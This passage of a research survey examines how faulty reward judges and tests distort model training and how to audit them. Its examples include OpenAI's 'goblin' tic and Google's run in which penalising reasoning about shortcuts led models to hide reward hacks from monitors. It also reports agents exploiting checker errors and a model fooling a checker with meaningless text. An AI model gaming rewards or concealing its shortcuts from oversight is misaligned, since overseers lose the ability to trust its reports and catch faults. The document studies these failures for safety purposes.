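OpenAI says errors can also spread through training data, because developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. If a reward has made a model mention goblins more often, some of those examples will mention goblins, and the next model will learn the habit by imitation before a judge has scored any of its answers. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

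GPT-5.5 was released without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit outlasted the feature for which OpenAI had designed the reward. It is uncertain how much of the habit came through the fine-tuning examples, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company does not say whether the faulty reward was still in use during part of that training.

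OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It also added an instruction to suppress the habit in GPT-5.5 in Codex, where employees had noticed it at once. Using several remedies together makes sense for a product, but if the goblins disappear from later models, nobody will be able to tell from that alone whether the reward or the reused examples had mattered more. A filter for creature words could also remove good text, as the legitimate mentions of frogs suggest, although losing some of it would probably do little harm.

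The goblin reward is the closer of OpenAI's two cases to an automated judge with a systematic error, although OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from an LLM judge, a reward model or something else. It is hard to say that any single score was wrong, because the developers had asked for playfulness and a goblin metaphor is arguably playful. The fault becomes plain only when thousands of answers use the same joke. A judge that scores each answer separately cannot detect this repetition, so making it more accurate on single answers might not have helped. A penalty for words that recur across many answers would address the problem more directly.

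### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, and models that reason step by step often mention in their reasoning that they are about to take one.

The following figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the drop in hacking-related terms might have concluded that the penalty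 was working.

Together, these figures give a rough idea of what changed. Suppose that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth, much less than the 61% drop in the count of hacking terms. A model can still mention a hack while using fewer of the words that Google counted, so the count is a poor way to estimate how many hacks became hidden.

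Unlike OpenAI's cases, this one includes a comparison. In a similar run after Google had hidden the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, according to Cheng's quotation. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. That is plausible, because the comparison counts against the alternative explanation that models write less about their methods as training goes on. Still, the conclusion rests on one pair of runs that were comparable but perhaps not identical.

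The run was also small and not part of any production model, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about the behaviour of Gemini 4 Argon, the model the safety report covers. Google had analysed the existing run to estimate the effects of training on a model's reasoning, and Dragan and Popa use it to explain why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's aim of reducing shortcuts was reasonable, but it made the mistake of letting the penalty depend on the model's reasoning. A model could then avoid some of the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. In the terms used earlier, a hack that the model didn't mention became an exploitable false positive, even if the judge recognised every hack that the model admitted to.

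This fault also makes other faults harder to find. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning, actions and final output was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests in programming tasks. It also reported that the agent had discovered two reward hacks affecting nearly all of its training environments. Both hacks exploited errors in automated checkers. If a model had learned not to mention its shortcuts, such a monitor would have to rely on the model's actions and final output alone.

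### Which faults developers notice

People noticed both of OpenAI's product faults before any formal test identified them. Expert testers sensed that something was off about GPT-4o, and users and a safety researcher noticed the verbal tics. Both faults were visible in ordinary conversations. Mentions of goblins, one of the tics, were also easy to count once someone thought to do so.

Many of the errors in the experiments would be much harder to spot this way. When Llama stopped naming the capitals of former states, it replied with a plain "I don't know", which looks like honest caution. A pretraining filter that removes dialect text also adds no strange words to the model's answers. If commercial judges cause losses like these, users may never connect the separate cases, and the developer will have nothing to investigate. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent things a model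 stops doing, compared with habits it adds to its answers.

Developers also choose which investigations to publish. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about GPT-4o, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and the company had withdrawn the update within days. The goblins were mostly amusing, and admitting to them did the company little harm. OpenAI would have less reason to report a fault if doing so revealed a valuable training method, or if nobody outside the company had noticed it. Anthropic's experiment on real coding tasks, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, does not make up for this selective reporting, because the researchers picked tasks whose loopholes they already knew.

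For these reasons, readers can't infer much from the number of published cases about how often training goes wrong, or whether bad targets are more common than faulty judges. The cases are more useful for showing that a mechanism found in small models can also operate in large ones. One well-traced case can be enough to show this, and the goblin case comes closest because OpenAI found both a reward that favoured words such as "goblin" and a matching rise in their use where the reward did not apply. A comparison run without that reward would have made the evidence much stronger.

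## Whether auditing a judge beforehand predicts the result of training

In most cases developers have reported, people noticed the fault only after training. A developer can instead audit the judge beforehand by comparing a sample of its verdicts with a more reliable reference, such as expert labels or a more thorough set of tests. How useful this is depends on whether the audit finds the judge's errors, whether those errors predict what training will do, and whether fixing them improves the trained model.

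Most published audits address only the first question, which researchers can answer by checking verdicts. Answering the second requires training models on the judge's verdicts and comparing the results with the audit. Answering the third requires training twice, once with the faulty judge and once with the repaired one.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts training

Developers usually audit a reward model with a benchmark of paired answers. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this number predicts the result of training. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Every reward model in turn then served as the true reward, with the other nine as judges. For each pairing,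 they calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge delivered:

share of gain = (R_judge − R_start) / (R_true − R_start).

Here R_start is the true reward at the start, R_judge is the true reward after optimising for the judge's score, and R_true is the true reward after optimising for it directly. If R_start is 2, R_judge is 5 and R_true is 6, optimising for the judge's score achieves 75% of the gain from optimising for the true reward directly.

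The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Judges with similar accuracy could produce quite different models. The test also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the ten judges differed mainly in how much random noise their training labels contained. Reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic errors.

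In a harder test, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 existing reward models, again using a separate reward model as the true reward. Plain accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, so they also tried to improve on it with a harm-aware version that ignores wrong rankings their theory classes as benign. Suppose the language model's answers to a question score 0.5 on average, and the reward model gives the better answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but the harm-aware version ignores it because both scores are below average, so training will make both answers less likely. If the worse answer had scored 0.7, both versions would count an error.

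The harm-aware version usually predicted better which reward model would train the best language model, but no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to errors on probable answers, which the theory also suggests, did not consistently help. The harm-aware version requires little extra computation compared with training. A developer has to sample answers from the language model to estimate the average score, but can reuse them for every reward model under test. The score applies only to that language model, which is appropriate if the same judge can suit one model and harm another.

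Large differences in judges' accuracy predict the result of training better than small ones. In *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare an answer with a reference, judges that were at most 81% accurate harmed training, while those that were at least 92% accurate helped. But in *xVerify* (2025), a more accurate checker added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. A judge can even become less safe to train with as its accuracy improves. This happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a checker and a model learned to fool it with meaningless text.

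### An audit of leaky tests

Zhang carried out the most direct test of an audit's predictions, using MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained some models with the original tests and others with the additional ones, keeping the tasks, random seeds and amount of training the same. Zhang preregistered the main predictions, fixing them before the data existed.

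Before training, each starting model wrote 16 programs for every task. The audit gave each task a score:

leakiness = (programs that pass the original tests but fail the additional ones) / (programs that pass the original tests).

If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the additional ones, the leakiness is 0.4. Zhang then trained on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs per set of tests. For the leaky runs, Zhang measured the share of rewarded programs that were false positives by the same definition.

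| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on tasks the audit flagged | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of false positives that Zhang confirmed as wrong programs | 48% | 45% | 63% |

In the Qwen runs, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives on the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Differences in task difficulty did not explain the correlation. However, the audit and the training measurement used the same two sets of tests, so a high correlation mainly shows that the errors stayed on the same tasks as the model changed. A developer can use the audit to predict where the tests will reward wrong code, but not how much harm those rewards will do.

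The map was incomplete because, when a model rarely solved a task, 16 attempts produced few passing programs to check. One task had four passing programs and no false positives, which is consistent with a true leakiness of up to 60%. Programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had seemed to have none.

The additional tests were also an imperfect reference. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed fewer than half as wrong programs. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Under the first version of Zhang's rules, 69% of the false positives had counted as wrong programs, so an auditor who trusted the additional tests, or checked the failures only once, would have overstated the problem.

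### Why accuracy on new tasks did not suffer

With the leaky tests, the Qwen model's reward in training was 8.37 percentage points higher than with the additional tests. On 292 new tasks, scored with the additional tests, the models trained with leaky tests were only 0.20 points worse (90% confidence interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse). Both groups of models improved on the starting model, so the gap was not small because training failed in both.

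Part of the explanation is that GRPO does not favour a wrong program over a right one in the same group when both pass the tests. All the reinforcement goes to wrong code only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 12–14% of the groups that contained a passing program.

Even in those groups, the model had little to learn that would apply to other tasks. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, one word earned the reward on every problem, but each MBPP task has its own gaps, and no single trick exploits them all. In the largest recurring set of errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. Yue and Vance's models likewise made most of their rewarded mistakes only on the questions where they had learned them.

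The leaky tests selected mistakes that the models already made before training, without making them more common. When Zhang filtered the untrained models' programs through these tests, most of the recurring wrong outputs appeared at least as often as after training. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share did not increase in later 800-step runs with the other two models, although a rise of about four points could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

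In Zhang's experiment, better tests made the training score more accurate but barely improved the model's ability. Larger models or longer tasks might respond differently, and the experiment could not reliably detect a loss of between 0.2 and 1.5 points. On new tasks whose own tests were leaky, the Qwen runs showed a loss of 1.6 points, but the DeepSeek runs showed a difference in the opposite direction. Repairing the tests need not take much work, since 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false positives.

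### Audits that look for unknown biases

Nobody can write an exhaustive set of tests for an essay or a piece of advice, so auditors look for features that sway the judge's verdicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measures 12 known biases separately from accuracy. On its scale of susceptibility, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 35.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 10.2. Even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of the biases.

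A list of known biases can direct attention to the wrong ones. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judges and found that answer order had little effect, at most 0.04 on the scale used. Style, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, had an effect of 0.10 to 0.76, although researchers had paid it much less attention.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from cases in which the judge contradicted human assessors instead of from a list. Its method, HUB-J, looks for features that could explain these disagreements. It then takes cases in which the judge and the assessors agreed, changes one feature of an answer, and counts how often the judge reverses its choice. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that the researchers used 1,830 unanimous disagreements from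 five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, and 39.4% of GPT-4o's. A professional tone reversed 15.4% on average, and technical jargon reversed 8.3%.

These rewrites are good evidence that the judges respond to presentation, though turning an answer into a list may also change how useful it is. They do not show that a model trained on the judges' verdicts would write more lists, which EconoTimes mentions only as a risk the researchers identified. A statistical correction undid about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias without changing the judges themselves. It might still not improve the trained model, because correcting one bias can push a model towards another.

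Human disagreements are expensive to collect, so *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses an LLM judge instead of people. A program repeatedly proposes features and keeps those that raise a reward model's score for an answer but lower the LLM judge's rating of it. The method found previously unknown biases in a leading reward model. Because it looks for disagreements between the reward model and the LLM judge, it cannot find biases they share, which are common. This method, too, identifies biases to test in a training experiment but does not predict the result.

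### Judges that become lenient with long rule lists

An audit can also go wrong if it tests the judge under conditions that differ from those in training. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The judges checked the rules both one at a time and all at once. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

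Giving a judge the rules as a list instead of separately changed how often it found a violation for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and nearly always made it more lenient. Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when its verdict on the list differs from what its verdicts on the separate rules imply. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations when the list had two rules and 40–80% when it had 57.

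Some of that growth would occur even if the list had no effect on how the judge reads a rule, because a single false alarm among the separate checks creates a conflict. If each check of a harmless answer had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 2% for two rules and 44% for 57. The rule-by-rule comparison is stronger evidence of leniency because it holds the rule and the conversation constant.

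The audit also doesn't show which verdict is right. A judge shown only the rule "Be creative" may apply it to a question that needs a plain answer, and seeing the full list of rules may correct that. In other cases, the judge seems to miss a real violation when it is given the full list. In an example on the project's website, Liao and colleagues show GPT-OSS-120B accepting a reply that urged a slightly drunk person to drive in place of a drunker friend, although the judge had objected when it checked the rule on illegal behaviour alone.

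Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Liao and colleagues had more success with rewriting the rules and with training the judge to make its verdict on the whole list match its separate verdicts. None of these experiments trained another model on the judge's verdicts. A developer who audits a judge one rule at a time and then trains with the whole list risks giving rewards with a more lenient judge than the one audited.

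### Google's guidance on auditing

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges. Under this method, developers have the judge score the same output several times to see whether the verdict changes, compare the judge with human experts, and use more than one judge. The report mentions no training experiment.

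The comparison with experts is the most useful of the three for predicting the result of training. Google advises against relying on raw agreement. If 90 of 100 answers are good, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches none of the bad answers. This judge scores zero on Youden's J and on measures that correct for chance agreement.

Scoring the same answers repeatedly mainly reveals random errors, and a judge with a blind spot may still score consistently. Comparing several judges can reveal some blind spots, but not those the judges share.

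### Why an audit goes out of date

A judge's error rates depend on the answers it sees, and those change as the model improves. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much the error rates varied across 35 coding agents. These are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The agents had tried to fix the same 250 software problems, and tests had recorded which fixes worked. Three LLM judges assessed the fixes without seeing the test results. Depending on the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of failed fixes, and GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69%.

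The judges were more likely to accept a failed fix when it came from a better agent. When Li compared failed fixes to the same problems, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which the judges accepted its failures averaged 0.82. In a further test on eight configurations of another coding agent, the correlation was 0.94. Li trained no models, so these figures do not show what would happen if a single model improved through training, or why the better agents' failures are harder to recognise.

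Correcting for error rates measured on an older version can make matters worse. Consider this invented example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| All answers accepted | 60% | 72% |

The judge's raw verdicts put the improvement at 12 percentage points, close to the true 10. If the developer applies the usual correction using the judge's error rates on the old version, the new version's estimated success rate is (0.72 − 0.40) / 0.40, or 80%, and the improvement appears to be 30 points. The correction counts the additional false positives as successes and magnifies them. In Li's data, reusing old error rates increased the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

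Judges of other kinds of answer show the same pattern. In a study by Zhou and colleagues (2025), cited by Gupta and Joshi, a judge caught far fewer of the wrong answers that stronger models wrote. Zhang also asked two large models to tell false positives from correct programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a false positive about 89% of the time when a model with 1.5 billion parameters had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. The other large model did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the difficulty seems to come more from the programs than from a judge favoring its own work.

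Training on a judge's verdicts can also change the judge's error rate. In Wang's experiments, judges came to accept far more wrong answers. The error rate of the leaky tests in Zhang's experiment was stable by comparison, probably because the model found no general way to exploit them. Wang's judges and Zhang's tests all had a substantial rate of false positives at the start, so a developer could not have predicted from that rate alone which audit would stay valid.

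### How many items an audit needs

A random sample can easily miss a rare kind of question. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the twelve answers about former capitals that had such wide effects were 1.6% of the 750 training questions. If a kind of question makes up 1.6% of all prompts, the chance that a random audit of 100 contains none is

(1 − 0.016)^100 ≈ 0.20.

| Items in the audit | Chance of none of this kind | Expected number |
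|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 4% | 3.2 |
| 625 | 0.004% | 10 |

One or two examples are too few to reveal a blind spot. The strictest judge in that experiment rejected 56% of right answers overall. A judge that did so at random would reject both of two right answers 31% of the time, but nine or more out of ten only 2.7% of the time. Even nine rejections out of ten would not prove a blind spot, because an auditor who checks 50 kinds of question this way should expect one or two to reach that level by chance. The auditor would need fresh examples to confirm each finding.

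An auditor who knows the kinds of question in advance can choose ten of each, which takes fewer questions than random sampling. With 30 kinds, 300 questions are enough. It is hard to make the categories narrow enough, as the example of the former capitals showed.

Rare features of answers are even harder to audit. Egashira and colleagues' runs produced up to 128,000 answers each. A phrase that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would appear about 13 times in such a run, even if training did nothing to encourage it, but an audit of 625 answers would miss it 94% of the time. The model may never exploit something so rare, but if it does, an audit that missed the phrase would have given no warning.

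### What a useful audit would measure

The evidence favours auditing the judge with the same instructions, rules and acceptance threshold that training will use. The audit should also include several answers to each question. Wen and colleagues found that this made the judge's accuracy a better predictor of the result of training, even when they kept the total number of answers constant.

Those answers should probably come from the model the developer intends to train. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from doing this, but the four models they compared were similar in size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Li's agents solved between 20% and 78% of the problems, and differences that large clearly changed the judges' errors.

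The audit should report false positives and false negatives separately for each kind of question. The auditor can find features that sway the judge by changing one at a time, as in *Auditing the Judge*. The audit should look most closely at the answers the judge scores highest, because training will make them more common. In Wen and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test pairs matched very good answers with middling ones. The best-of-n sampling or short training run that Lamparth and colleagues recommend for bias corrections would resemble training more closely. Repeating the audit during the full run shows when the first results no longer apply.

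None of these studies tested such an audit as a whole, but its cost is easy to estimate. With 30 kinds of question, ten questions per kind and eight answers per question, the judge has to assess 2,400 answers. At about $0.001 to $0.015 per verdict, the prices in Soumik's comparison, this costs $2.40 to $36. Lambert estimates that a preference label from a person costs $1 to $10. At that price, having people check every answer to produce the reference labels would cost $2,400 to $24,000. Five such audits over the course of a training run would cost up to about $120,000, and experts might charge more.

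The reference labels are easy to get only when a reliable program can supply them. Zhang's audit needed 4,000 programs for the 250 training tasks, but someone else had already generated the additional tests. Using the judge's own verdicts as well reduces the number of labels needed only slightly. In Li's comparison of coding agents, with 80 labelled tasks, this narrowed the confidence intervals by 5%, equivalent to needing about 10% fewer labels for the same precision.
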